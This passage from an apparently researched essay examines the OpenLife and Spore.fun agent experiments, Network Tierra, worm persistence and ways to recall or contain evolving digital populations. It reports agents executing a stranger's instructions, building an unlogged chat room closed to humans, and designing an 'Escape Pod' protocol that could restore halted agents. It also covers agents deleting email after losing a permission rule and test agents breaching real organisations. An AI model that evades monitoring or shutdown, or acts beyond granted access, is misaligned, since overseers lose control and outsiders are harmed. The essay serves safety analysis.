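Masumori and colleagues tested whether the agents had diverged by converting their writing into points in space, with texts of similar content close together, and calculating a silhouette score. For any text, let *a* be its average distance from other texts by the same agent and *b* its average distance from those of the most similar other agent. The score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.5, the score is 0.2. A score near zero means the agents are hard to tell apart.

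The score for text the agents wrote without an incoming message rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above its starting level. The score for their Discord conversations stayed near zero. Masumori and colleagues caution that this reflects what the agents were concerned with, not a stable personality.

Differences between the underlying models could account for part of the rise in the score. The six agents used four families of model, and not all of them were running from the beginning, so the mix of models changed as the score rose. Comparing sami and uro, which both ran on Claude, would be more informative. Still, the agents clearly produced different things, with sami writing essays, uro composing more than a thousand pieces of music, and liv making animations out of text characters.

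They also took on different roles in the group. Other agents addressed sami most often, while liv addressed others most often and nyx had little contact with the rest. But nyx was the only agent running on the small local model, so its isolation may have had a technical cause.

### What strangers could make them do

As with Spore.fun, outsiders could influence the agents by writing to them. An unsolicited email gave liv an access key for an online service, and liv used the key to run a command before checking who had sent the email. A stranger asked for a game in a comment, which was largely why sami built one. Masumori and colleagues report that neither case ended badly. The first could have ended badly because liv had executed a stranger's instructions on a real machine.

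The agents later kept a record of how far they trusted each contact. When one of them exposed a fraudulent job marketplace, the others received a warning. They also built a system in which established agents vouched for one another by signing summaries of their memories. This addressed the problem of telling an autonomous agent from a human who prompts a model and presents the output as an agent's, which Spore.fun had tried to solve with hardware.

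Here, unlike in Spore.fun, the defences came at least partly from the agents. It is hard to tell how much they contributed, because the researchers changed the system throughout the run, often at the agents' request. The agents could also find out that they were in an artificial-life experiment, and several discussed it. Masumori and colleagues treat the collaboration between researchers and agents as part of their method, arguing that an unchanging system couldn't show how agents build a niche for themselves. That is reasonable for a first exploration, but it means the run can't show what the agents would have done without help.

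### The first five dollars

In June, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays compiled by sami, an OpenLife agent. Masumori and colleagues describe this as the first income an OpenLife agent earned outside any task they had assigned, and call the amount negligible.

The agent's blog gives different accounts of its earnings and spending. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, by samiopenlife, reports that the agent earned $50 in its second week by building a bot for a client. This may be consistent with the paper if the researchers arranged the job. The $2,370 is more doubtful. It is exactly 79 times $30, which the post gives as the daily budget, and *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost* gives the same total for 75 days. The paper's own figures, $600 and then $15 a day from 9 May, come to roughly $1,150 by mid-June. The language model that wrote the posts seems to have multiplied the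 daily budget by the number of days instead of adding up actual payments.

Sales later improved a little. *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells* reports eleven sales by 12 August, for a total of $55, which was less than four days' allowance. According to the same post, Masumori had set up the files, the shop and the payments because the agent could not.

The agent also submitted a paper about itself to ALIFE 2026, the field's annual conference. By its account, reviewers objected that its energy came from outside, that it had not compared itself with anything and that it had both produced and analysed the data. Workshop organisers accepted a later paper, *What It's Like to Be Told Good News*, based on a survey of the six agents. The agents rated their desire to persist at 6.8 out of 7 and their fear of forced sleep at 2.5. These ratings are weak evidence of what the agents want, if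 they want anything. Their instructions described them as artificial life, and their software treated running out of money as death, so one would expect the model to write that it strongly wished to continue.

The workshop was part of a wider shift in the field. ALIFE 2026's *Artificial Life in the Wild* (2026), a call for papers by Hu, Rong and Joel Lehman, invites reports on agents "loose on the internet" and lists stewardship and decommissioning among its topics. The conference's draft programme scheduled the workshop for the morning of 20 August and another, on safety and security in ecologies of autonomous agents, for that afternoon.

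### Platforms as a brake

Account bans restrained the agents more visibly than anything the experimenters did. GitHub, where programmers share code, banned sami within its first week. The blogging sites dev.to and Zenn later banned it too, and another site limited how often it could post. Masumori and colleagues observe that the internet is built for human users at every step, with phone verification and CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep programs out.

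Spore.fun depended on X in the same way. X limited each account to 2,400 posts a day, prohibited repetitive automated posting and required a verified phone number from anyone using its developer interface. In April 2025 it also banned "inauthentic" accounts and behaviour. The posting limit can't have mattered much, because the original agent averaged only about 140 posts a day. X's power to suspend the account mattered more, because without the account an agent would have lost its means of attracting buyers. Hu and Rong conclude that a sealed processor gives an agent only provisional independence. In their later paper on what they call sovereign agents, which *Conversable Complexity* summarises, they treat autonomy as dependent on infrastructure as well as on the model's abilities.

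Platform enforcement is a limited check on these agents, because platforms enforce their rules for their own reasons and banning an account doesn't stop the agent using it. Within hours of the GitHub ban, according to sami openlife, one collaborator had set up a replacement code server and another had given the agent its own rented machine so that the experiment could continue.

Bans could also select for concealment. Accounts that look automated are the most likely to be banned, and sami openly presented itself as an AI. In a population that reproduced, agents that passed for human would keep their accounts longer and leave more descendants, even if nobody had designed them to deceive. Neither experiment showed this, but the reasoning is the same as for the Avida organisms that evolved to behave differently in a test.

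Masumori and colleagues are more hopeful about dependence. Their agents needed money, platforms, human helpers and recognition from other agents, and the researchers suggest that an agent with such needs has reasons not to harm those who meet them. They have so far seen no harmful escalation, seizure of resources or attempt to get around containment, but they caution that the experiment was too contained for this to guarantee anything. Their argument also weakens as the project succeeds, because an agent that earns enough to support itself needs its helpers less.

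### Sealed agents and off switches

The two projects had these safeguards:

| Safeguard | Spore.fun | OpenLife |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Developers could terminate any agent | Researchers could halt any agent |
| Spending limit | Whatever the agent's tokens would pay for | $600 at first, then $15 a day |
| Platform rules | Posting limits, automation rules, phone checks | Account bans, phone checks, CAPTCHAs |
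| Human veto | Developers controlled the launch code; token holders voted on children's traits | People created accounts and supervised kei's code changes |
| Instruction against self-preservation | The rules made survival the aim | Researchers removed it |

OpenLife's spending limit was firmer than Spore.fun's. In Spore.fun, an agent could spend more as it attracted more money. The original agent's wallet held about $114,000 in May 2025. If all of that could have been converted into cash, it would have covered OpenLife's daily allowance for more than twenty years.

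OpenLife's other safeguard was monitoring, which the agents' projects complicated. One of the first things sami built was AI Bar, a chat room that kept no logs and that humans could not enter. The researchers had their agents' session transcripts, so they could presumably read those agents' side of a conversation there, but they would not have had the same access to an outside agent's records.

Masumori and colleagues removed the instruction against self-preservation because they could not study self-preservation in agents told to avoid it. They relied instead on the budget, the monitoring and the power to halt an agent. They had some reason for caution, because Masumori and Ikegami had found in an earlier simulation that language-model agents short of resources sometimes put their own survival ahead of an assigned task and even attacked competitors.

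A trusted execution environment prevents the server's owner from reading the agent's key or changing its program, but the owner can still shut the server down. Spore.fun's developers could therefore run their agents in such an environment and still terminate them.

If people could only stop an agent, its behaviour while running would still be its own. Spore.fun's developers could do more, since they rewrote the launch procedure twice. Hu and Rong ask whether agents that need so much protection are really evolving in the wild. Even an off switch would shape a population if developers used it selectively, for example by shutting down every agent that embarrassed them, because they would be choosing which agents survived.

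Another agent, tee_hee_he, was independent only for a limited time. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), the agent's passwords and wallet key existed only inside a sealed processor, so no developer could act in its name during the run. A timed release provided a way to recover them. With this arrangement, an experimenter could prove that nobody had interfered and still regain control of the account.

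An off switch also works only if someone knows where the agent is running and has authority over the machine. Spore.fun's agents stayed on Phala's servers, and Phala's founder ran the experiment. Hu and Rong also describe markets in which an agent can rent computers from many owners and move between them, which they say makes it highly resilient to shutdown. An agent that moved this way could stay sealed while its makers lost the ability to turn it off. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) speculates about agents that go feral after the people they worked for have died.

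OpenLife's agents also designed a way to move between machines. Under their "Escape Pod" protocol, once the group agreed that an agent's host machine had died, an encrypted copy of the agent could migrate to another. Masumori and colleagues present this as mutual aid and don't report that any agent used it. But the other agents might not be able to tell a deliberate halt from a broken server, and the protocol could then restore an agent that the researchers had meant to stop. The researchers could prevent this by halting the whole group, or by cutting off its money if they still supplied it.

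## Removing an evolving population from a network

OpenLife's Escape Pod protocol was a plan for restoring an agent after its machine failed. Recovery was simpler in Network Tierra. Ray's software killed every organism on a node at intervals, and their relatives from other nodes migrated in and repopulated it.

Ray (1997) explains in *The Apocalypse* that he added this function to favour migrants, not as an off switch. But his tests also showed the effects of repeatedly wiping out part of an evolving population.

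### Hundreds of apocalypses in a week

The function took a week to get right. When immigrants reached the emptied node, several parts of the software failed because they couldn't handle an organism arriving in an empty soup. Ray had apparently solved these problems by 21 June 1996, and he left four nodes running for a week to make sure.

One node had an apocalypse every million instructions, and the other three had one every 20 million. By 27 June, each node had executed between 599 million and 1,803 million instructions. The network had therefore gone through about 820 to 1,970 apocalypses, depending on which node had the more frequent ones. The population survived them all, even though most migrants were still getting lost in transit.

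In the next run, which began on 2 July, each node had an apocalypse every twenty million instructions. Ray followed one recovery in the log:

| Time on 3 July | Organisms on the node | Instructions per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10:51 (apocalypse) | 237 | 9,900 |
| 11:09 | 2 | 935 |
| 11:34 | 10 | 664 |
| 11:36 | 71 | 8,264 |
| 11:51 | 224 | 9,345 |

Immigrants of various sizes kept arriving and dying out before one established a population. The soup took about an hour to fill, though Ray had seen it recover almost immediately on other occasions. Much of the delay was due to the slow machine, which took 43 of the 60 minutes to run its first two million instructions.

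This recovery worried Ray. If apocalypses struck all four nodes at nearly the same time, no node would have emigrants to send, and the whole population would die out.

### Four empty nodes, or 140

If each node is empty 5% of the time, independently of the others, four nodes are all empty at once 0.05⁴ of the time, or about six times in a million. For 140 nodes the figure is 0.05¹⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁸².

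Ray's worry was reasonable for four nodes. If every recovery had been as slow as the one on 3 July, each node would have been nearly empty a little over half the time, and all four would have been nearly empty at once roughly 10% of the time. With 140 nodes, the whole network would practically never have been nearly empty, even with recoveries this slow.

Real nodes aren't independent. The apocalypse followed a count of instructions, so identical idle machines that started together would also have lost their organisms together. According to *Network Tierra*, the apocalypse struck at random intervals by 1998, which made such coincidences less likely. Empty nodes also send no migrants, so each one slows the recovery of the others. The nodes all ran much the same program too, so they could fail together. The message-handling fault of February 1997 could leave any node permanently empty after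 its next apocalypse, and a burst of messages could trigger the fault on several nodes at once.

On a large network, shared causes like these matter far more than coincidence. A single fault that emptied every node at once 0.1% of the time would threaten the population more than coincidence would on any network of three or more nodes.

Anyone who wants to remove the population has to clear all the nodes at the same time, because clearing them one by one gives the organisms a chance to return. CAIDA, a group that measures internet traffic, describes this problem with the first version of the Code Red worm in 2001. The worm lived only in memory, so restarting a computer removed it. But the computer was still vulnerable, and each new copy of the worm probed the same list of addresses in the same order, so the computer was likely to be reinfected.

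Clearing nodes in turn should also make an evolving population harder to remove. Ray used the same treatment to favour migrants, so the longer it continues, the better the survivors should become at moving to other nodes.

### How many births a clean-up allows

A simple model shows how evolution could defeat a removal that would otherwise succeed. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose there are *N* copies of an organism when removal begins. Each copy reproduces at rate *b*, and the clean-up removes each one at a higher rate, *d*. On average, *N*e^(−(*d*−*b*)*t*) copies remain after time *t*. Births continue during the decline at *b* times the current population, so the expected total number of births before the population dies out is *Nb*/(*d*−*b*).

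Suppose that a fraction *u* of these births are mutants that resist removal, and each mutant has probability *p* of founding a lasting lineage. The expected number of such lineages is *upNb*/(*d*−*b*). If they arise independently, the chance of at least one is about 1 − exp(−*upNb*/(*d*−*b*)).

With *b* = 1, *u* = 0.00001 and *p* = 0.5, the results are:

| Copies at the start (*N*) | Removal rate (*d*) | Further births | Chance of survival |
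|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 100,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 100,000 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 1,000,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 11 | 10,000 | 5% |

Removing a small population slowly can be as risky as removing a large one quickly. If removal is only 10% faster than reproduction, 10,000 organisms will produce as many new copies before dying out as 100,000 would if removal were twice as fast as reproduction.

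The model optimistically assumes that no copy is resistant when removal begins. If a fraction *u* of the original copies is already resistant, the chance of survival rises from 5% to about 10% in the first row of the table and from 39% to about 63% in the second.

The value of *u* depends on how the removal works. Levy's comparison with DDT fits a clean-up that recognises organisms by their code, as antivirus software does, because a mutation in the recognised part could let an organism evade it. The comparison doesn't fit the apocalypse, because the Tierra program erased the whole soup from outside and organisms had no instruction that could stop it. For organisms on that node, *u* was effectively zero, and a lineage could survive only if it had members elsewhere.

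### How long worms have lasted

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) opens with a fictional passage in which the maker of a network worm boasts that "it can't be killed" while the net exists. Real worms provide some evidence on this. Researchers can use them to test how well clean-ups outpace copying, but not how often mutants would resist clean-up, because people wrote every new version of these worms.

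Conficker is the best-measured case. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just repaired, infecting computers whose owners hadn't installed the repair. Each infected machine contacted a changing list of web addresses every day for instructions. Defenders registered or blocked those addresses, which mostly cut the worm's programmers off from the machines. The adaptation that followed was the work of those programmers, as with Spore.fun's snipers. According to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010), they responded with variants that used more addresses, and the defenders had to contact the operators of more than 100 top-level domains, such as .com.

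In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) studied what happened to machines infected with Conficker after the worm's creators abandoned them. They used records from servers that defenders had set up at the seized addresses, which infected machines kept contacting. A machine's internet address can change daily, so counting addresses over a week would have counted some machines several times. The researchers instead averaged the number of different addresses per hour, and fitted a curve of growth and decline to the data for each of 62 countries.

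Conficker infections peaked around the end of 2010, two years after the repair came out. They then fell by 37% a year in the median country, by about 23% in the slowest and by more than 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. If infections kept falling by 37% a year, a million would take about thirty years to fall to one. Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* reports a later Conficker Working Group estimate of over 600,000 addresses. This is roughly what another year of 37% decline would give, though addresses and machines aren't the same thing.

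Some countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on how fast Conficker infections declined. They suggest that internet providers may have ignored Conficker because its creators no longer controlled it. An abandoned population of digital organisms could also last if it did so little harm that nobody thought it worth removing.

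An evolving population that declined at Conficker's rate would be dangerous. If each infected machine had passed the worm on once a year, a population of a million infected machines, shrinking by 37% a year, would have produced about 2.1 million further infections. With the illustrative values of *u* and *p*, about eleven resistant lineages would have become established, and the population would almost certainly have survived.

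Other worms have survived attempts to remove them. *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) reports that Microsoft's removal tool was still deleting 500 to 800 copies of Blaster a day more than two years after the worm's outbreak.

The Mozi worm seems to have stopped declining. It infects devices such as routers and video recorders, and each device stores the worm and passes it on, so there is no central server to seize. In late 2023, someone sent out a replacement program that removed Mozi from a device, installed itself and did nothing on the network. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen searched for remaining infections in 2025 and identified an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day. The number stayed fairly stable and was close to what other researchers had found before the replacement went out.

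The typical infection that Mohammed and colleagues observed lasted only about ten hours, so devices were losing the worm quickly, but new infections were replacing the losses just as fast. In the model's terms, *d* was high but no higher than *b*. The worm did not need to adapt, since the same five variants circulated throughout and all the exploits were old. Mohammed and colleagues suggest that owners were not repairing their devices or kept connecting new vulnerable ones.

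Some worms probably do die out. John (2026), who had worked at the security company Team Cymru, wrote on a network operators' mailing list that he had looked for Slammer from many points on the internet a few years earlier and found no sign of it. He also said he would be very surprised if Code Red were still around. This is one person's search, but it is useful because researchers are more likely to write papers about the worms that survived.

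### Ways to recall a population

A recall can work in several ways:

| Method | Who has to act | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the program | Every owner | Owners who refuse or whom nobody can reach |
| Central list of nodes | Whoever keeps the list | Nodes that accept messages from unlisted machines |
| Sterile copies | Someone able to reach every node | Survivors that spread again, or mutants that regain fertility |
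| Expiry date | Nobody, after the programmer has set it | Mutation, or people who alter the software |
| Cutting off funds | Whoever pays | Savings and earnings |

*Stopping the program.* In *Commitment*, Ray (1995) said that owners could stop Tierra at any time and for any reason, and that this would be "a local catastrophe" for the organisms. Each owner therefore has complete control of one node, but recalling the organisms requires every owner to act. In *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase*, Ray (1996) hoped that thousands of people would take part. If there were 5,000 owners, each 99.9% likely to stop the program when asked, the chance that all of them would is less than 1%, and on average five nodes would still be running.

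Five computers still running Tierra would matter less than five still infected with Conficker. Tierra didn't copy itself, so after an owner removed the program, the organisms could return to that computer only if someone reinstalled it. Each removal would therefore reduce the space available to the organisms, and no mutation inside the virtual machine could reverse that.

Recall was easier in the tests because Ray's group started the program on other institutions' machines by logging in remotely, and could presumably stop it the same way. In *Commitment*, Ray wrote that the designers would ideally have accounts on all participating machines so that they could install new versions themselves. Such accounts would also make recall quick, but anyone who broke into the designers' system might gain access to thousands of other people's computers.

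Deleting a node from Tierra's list had no lasting effect, because the program added any machine that sent it a message. If the software had accepted messages only from nodes on a central list, whoever kept the list could have stopped all migration at once by emptying it.

The apocalypse would then have killed the isolated populations, with no immigrants to replace them. Populations on the nodes with the message-handling fault had already died out this way by accident. At 9,900 instructions per second, a node would reach its next apocalypse within 34 minutes on the July schedule. At the slowest speed in the July log, it could take more than eight hours, and a node whose owner was using the computer would take longer. Since no organism could influence the list or the apocalypse, this seems the most promising way to recall a population like Ray's. But it relies on every node running the program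 as written, and the workshop participants had already accepted that a hijacker might set up fake nodes.

Each device infected with Mozi keeps its own list of 128 others, because the network has no central list. It retains the ones that respond, so long-lived devices end up on many lists. Mohammed and colleagues found 83 devices that stayed active throughout their measurements. These made up 0.02% of the network, but 71% of the other nodes had listed them at some point. Removing them could make it much harder for the rest to stay in contact. The researchers also suggest filling the devices' lists with false entries. Either method would break up the network without removing the malware from the devices.

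*Sterile copies.* Mozi's replacement program was a sterile copy: it took over a device but didn't spread from it. It apparently didn't reach every infected device or keep the worm from returning. Sterile organisms would be even less effective in a Tierra soup, because the reaper would eventually kill them and they would leave no offspring, so someone would have to keep sending more. Copies that reproduce for a while before becoming sterile would spread further, but mutants that stayed fertile would outbreed them, as happened with Askenazi's suicidal replicators.

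*Expiry dates.* A programmer could put an expiry date in the organism's genome or in the software that runs it. The choice matters because mutation can destroy a date in the genome. Suppose that this has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening at each birth, and that losing the date has no effect until the date arrives. After 3,947 generations, the number recorded for the node in the July log, about 4% of its organisms would have lost the date, or nine out of 237. Those nine could refill the soup when the others expired. The true number would probably be higher, because an organism without the extra code would have less to copy.

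An expiry date in the software can't mutate away, because the program that runs the organisms doesn't evolve, as Ray pointed out in *Containment*. Someone could still reset a computer's clock or distribute a version without the date, which Tierra's licence would have allowed. Either would take a deliberate act, whereas most other recalls can fail simply because owners do nothing.

Cutting off funds suits language-model agents that rent their computers. It is slower than a direct off switch like the one Spore.fun's developers had, because an agent with savings can keep paying for its server. If the agents reproduce, it also selects for those that earn their own money, and these will be the hardest to remove the same way next time.

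### Recalling a reserve that was meant to last

Ray worried that his reserve would end too soon. In *Commitment*, he predicted that owners would probably stop the program within days, weeks or months if they got nothing in return. He planned to give them a tool for watching the organisms on any node, but doubted that would be enough to keep them interested. He wrote that if the complexity he wanted began to evolve, the reserve "should become a permanent fixture within the net".

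He compared this with saving rainforest. He thought a reserve would have failed if people turned it into pasture five thousand years from now, because species survive or die out over thousands or millions of years. By that standard, recalling a thriving digital reserve would also be a failure.

Organisms in a permanent reserve would be harder to recall. A successful reserve would have more nodes and more organisms, so more organisms would be born during any removal that acted on the organisms themselves. The organisms would also have had longer to evolve ways of surviving local catastrophes. The people best placed to shut the reserve down would have spent years building it, and companies might by then be breeding products from its organisms. Some of the original owners would have changed jobs or forgotten that the program was running.

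A renewable expiry date would solve part of this problem. The software could stop after a year unless the owner chose to continue, so the reserve could last as long as enough people wanted it. Forgotten nodes, which a recall is least likely to reach, would shut down without anyone having to find them. But the expiry date would make the experiment harder to sustain, since Ray needed owners to run the program for years and expected them to tire even of reinstalling it. His sections on commitment and containment explain how a single owner could leave but include no procedure for closing the whole reserve.

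## Who may consent to such an experiment, and on what conditions

Ray asked for consent from the people whose computers would run Tierra. They would volunteer, read about the known risks in the documentation, and stop the program if they changed their minds. This works fairly well for the computers' owners, but it does nothing for other people on the same network, who might notice the organisms only because their connections had slowed down.

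Researchers were discussing their responsibilities before Tierra went onto a network. In *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* (1990), the physicist Farmer, who had helped steer Ray towards a virtual machine, and the lawyer Belin predicted that artificial organisms able to reproduce and evolve would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years. They thought the effects could exceed those of the industrial revolution or nuclear weapons. They also thought abandoning the research wouldn't prevent such organisms, which would probably emerge whether or not anyone studied artificial life as a science, so they wanted people to start shaping the outcome early. They feared military use most, because self-reproducing weapons might be impossible to dismantle even if everyone later agreed to try.

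They said much less about who should approve an experiment. For the programs of their day they relied on containment, which they said "all responsible researchers" practised. This was a custom that nobody enforced, and Ray's reserve would have complied with it while spreading to thousands of machines.

Slack quotes Langton, the other researcher who had suggested the virtual machine, as saying that humans had gained the power to extinguish life by the middle of the twentieth century and would be able to create it by the middle of the twenty-first. Langton found it hard to say which power carried the heavier responsibility. Like Farmer and Belin, he asked for seriousness but didn't set specific conditions for experimenters to meet.

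### What the word "reserve" adds to the case

In *Narratives of Artificial Life*, the literary scholar Katherine Hayles questions the language of Ray's proposal. She points to a sentence in which Ray describes introducing "the natural form and process of life into an artificial medium". Ray calls only the medium artificial, which implies that the programs are natural.

Hayles notes that Tierra's output was a set of bar graphs showing how many programs there were of each length. People studied the code and described what they found as a struggle between hosts and parasites. She doesn't think Ray added these terms as decoration, since he had designed the system to do what they describe, but she objects that they make the execution of code look like the behaviour of creatures with purposes.

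Ray's comparison with a rainforest supports the case for release by suggesting that the network would protect something valuable. Some inconvenience to a forest reserve's neighbours can be justified because its species already exist and might otherwise be lost. The digital reserve would have been empty until Ray put organisms into it. Unless we assume the programs are alive, the project is a computing experiment on other people's machines, and its scientific and commercial benefits have to justify it. Those benefits are a good reason to ask for volunteers, but a weaker reason to burden anyone else.

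The same language exaggerates the danger. The fear that organisms would run wild, which the Tierra workshop had dismissed, comes largely from picturing them as caged animals. Hayles's reading weakens both the hope and the fear, but parasites did copy themselves using their neighbours' instructions, whatever one calls them. A computer owner deciding whether to join would learn more from figures on traffic and processor time than from the word "reserve".

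### People who share the network, the market or the platform

In August 1997, Tierra accounted for up to half of the traffic at some sites. Ray's group could not have asked everyone who used those connections for permission. Institutions usually let an administrator decide what their network may carry. The administrator's agreement to a fixed amount of traffic could reasonably stand in for the users' consent, because the administrator has a duty to them and can cut off the experiment.

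It is harder to find anyone who could consent on behalf of a market. Spore.fun's agents sold tokens to anyone who wanted them. Hu and Rong acknowledge that people who trade meme coins often understand the risks, but ask whether anyone had adequately explained the added risk of dealing with an autonomous agent. They also point out that the agents' behaviour could have economic consequences for unrelated people who used the same blockchain but had not chosen to buy the tokens.

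Most of the original agent's posts on X were replies to other accounts. The platform's rules allowed some automated accounts, but that doesn't mean users had agreed to be part of an organism's environment. A clear label would have let them decide whether to answer. Even then, they could not easily have withdrawn, because what they had written stayed in the agent's memory.

Hu and Rong also ask who is responsible for what an agent's children and grandchildren do. They consider the original developers, the agent itself, and the people who choose to do business with it. They think holding the agent responsible would be legally and practically problematic. It could pay compensation only from its own wallet, and switching it off would not repay anyone. The customers did not write the rules of reproduction, which leaves the developers as the most plausible candidates.

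Many legal systems hold the keeper of a dangerous animal liable whether or not the keeper foresaw the particular injury. A similar rule would suit developers who start a breeding population, even if they could not have foreseen what a descendant would do, because choosing to let the offspring vary is part of the experiment. The rule would be difficult to apply if token holders had voted for the harmful trait, or if the agent had moved to a rented machine whose owner knew nothing about it.

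Hu and Rong's last question is whether regulators could oversee an economy of such agents at all. They then doubt whether anyone should do this research. If open-ended evolution requires contact with the real world, researchers can't achieve it without exposing people to increasingly capable systems. This dilemma depends on that premise, but the evidence that closed systems must stall is weak. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports an experiment that evolved the prompts of language-model agents in a simulated market, where no outside trader could lose money.

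### Can anyone agree to a surprise?

Informed consent normally requires a description of the foreseeable risks. The organisers of an open-ended experiment hope for results they can't foresee, so they can't describe everything a volunteer might be agreeing to.

Volunteers may also not know how often digital evolution produces surprising results. Lehman and colleagues observe that experienced researchers take such results for granted but rarely write about them in the academic literature. They also recommend careful supervision when anyone applies digital evolution to real systems.

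Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* why control is difficult. They distinguish between what the experimenter wants, what the system rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. Biological evolution rewards survival and reproduction, but people pursue food and sex, even when overeating harms them or contraception prevents reproduction. Tierra's organisms had no desires, but in the November 1996 test the system's reward differed from the experimenter's aim. Ray wanted organisms that sensed the network, but the test rewarded fast copying, and the organisms lost the ability to sense it.

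Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives without choosing the products. They leave open the possibility of control. Breeders produced tame foxes in only thirty generations by choosing which ones would breed, whereas cane toads set loose in Australia caused ecological havoc and failed to control the pest they were meant to eat.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network that announced the paper, their main recommendation is that the reproduction of AI systems must stay under complete and centralised human control. The technology magazine Stuff reports that they consider catastrophe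 less likely under a breeder's control, but escape still possible. A published reply, *Domesticated, not feral*, disputes that evolvable AI is already a Darwinian threat. Müller and colleagues answered that the threat is "too grave to be left to intuition".

Their rule would exclude Ray's reserve, which was meant to let organisms reproduce without anyone controlling it. But the rule seems too broad as a general test for digital organisms. Tierra's organisms also reproduced without anyone's approval on a laptop with no network connection, where they could harm nobody because they couldn't affect anything outside it.

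Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, state the difficulty mathematically. They imagine an observer who watches a system for some time and then tries to predict its later outputs. The system is novel if, for every later output, there is a still later one that the observer would predict less well. It is learnable if watching for longer improves the predictions. The definition comes from Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, who warn that the danger grows when such a system acts immediately on its environment.

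The estimated risk of an output is the average harm an observer expects from it, given what the observer knows at the time. The output is acceptable if this risk is no more than a set limit. A later output may exceed the limit even if an earlier one did not, so an owner who approves today's organisms has not approved their descendants.

Sheth and colleagues tell people who expect cooperation to emerge by itself that coordination in a controlled setting may not last in an open one. They accept that open-ended search can make other systems more robust, but think it still needs safety analysis. Sceptics argue that constraints either won't work or will destroy what makes the systems useful. Sheth and colleagues reply that they don't want to constrain development broadly, although elsewhere they say people must address the risks "before further development". They seem to mean that research can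 continue while deployment waits.

### Limits on resources and reach

An output can be hard to predict without being harmful, since nothing in the definition of novelty makes *h* increase. If software outside the organisms guarantees that *h*(*A*) is at most *ε* for every output it lets through, the estimated risk can't exceed *ε*, however badly the observer predicts what the organisms will do.

A guaranteed limit on traffic is practical. Tierra's unexplained burst of emigration in 1997 reached almost 20,000 bytes per second. A cap of 5,000 bytes per second on each node would have cut it to about a quarter without anyone having to understand it. With that cap, the administrator of a site with ten nodes and a line that carried 200,000 bytes per second could have agreed in advance to let Tierra use at most a quarter of the line.

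Limits of this kind restrict evolution less than some that Sheth and colleagues propose, such as keeping the system close to behaviour already known to be safe. Under a cap on traffic, organisms can still evolve strange behaviour as long as their traffic stays below the cap.

The same approach fails when the harm doesn't depend on quantity. An agent can reveal a password or defraud someone in a single short message. OpenLife's daily allowance limited what its agents could spend, but didn't prevent one from running a command with a key that a stranger had sent. Experimenters would also have to limit which accounts, services and machines an agent can act on. Such limits would have defeated much of the purpose of Spore.fun, which was to expose the agents to strangers and markets.

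The limits also have to be kept where the organisms can't change them. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent running on OpenClaw, the software underneath OpenLife, that was told to ask before acting on its user's email. As its working memory filled up, the software discarded that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. The user couldn't stop it remotely. Ordinary operation can erase an instruction in an agent's memory, just as it can erase an expiry date in a genome. It is much more secure to have the mail server withhold the permission.

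Limits on resources and reach deal with most of the problem for a reserve like Ray's, provided that the interpreter enforces them correctly, but with much less of it for agents meant to talk and trade with the public.

### Testing on a closed network first

A natural condition is that researchers test the organisms on a closed network before asking outsiders to take part. Ecoffet and colleagues similarly recommend studying control in systems that are "low-stakes but representative". They suggest running an evolving system for a while, then copying its state into several independent runs that use different random numbers. If the runs end up very different, researchers can infer little from a single test about what the next release will do.

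A small closed network is enough to reveal faults such as the crash of May 1996 or mutants that send too many requests. But the overloading of slow lines between sites arose from the larger network. To reproduce it, a laboratory would have had to imitate those lines and the traffic of their regular users.

A test without incidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose 60 nodes run for 30 days, or 1,800 node-days, without an incident. When no incidents occur in *n* independent trials, the highest plausible rate at 95% confidence is approximately 3/*n*, which here is one incident per 600 node-days. At that rate, a reserve of 5,000 nodes could have about eight incidents a day.

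The 60 nodes would have to run for about 250 years without an incident to show, with the same confidence, that the reserve would have no more than one incident a year. That figure holds only if the organisms stay the same, and the experimenters want them to evolve. Caution is also warranted because the Avida organisms passed a test by behaving differently during it.

Closed testing is a good way to find common faults, but it can't show that a large release is safe. It makes more sense as the first stage of a gradual expansion, in which each increase in size has its own limits and requires a new decision about whether to continue.

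The network must also actually be closed, because AI systems have breached outside organisations during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what was supposed to be an isolated security test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press accounts, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely cause. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during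 misconfigured tests dating back to April.

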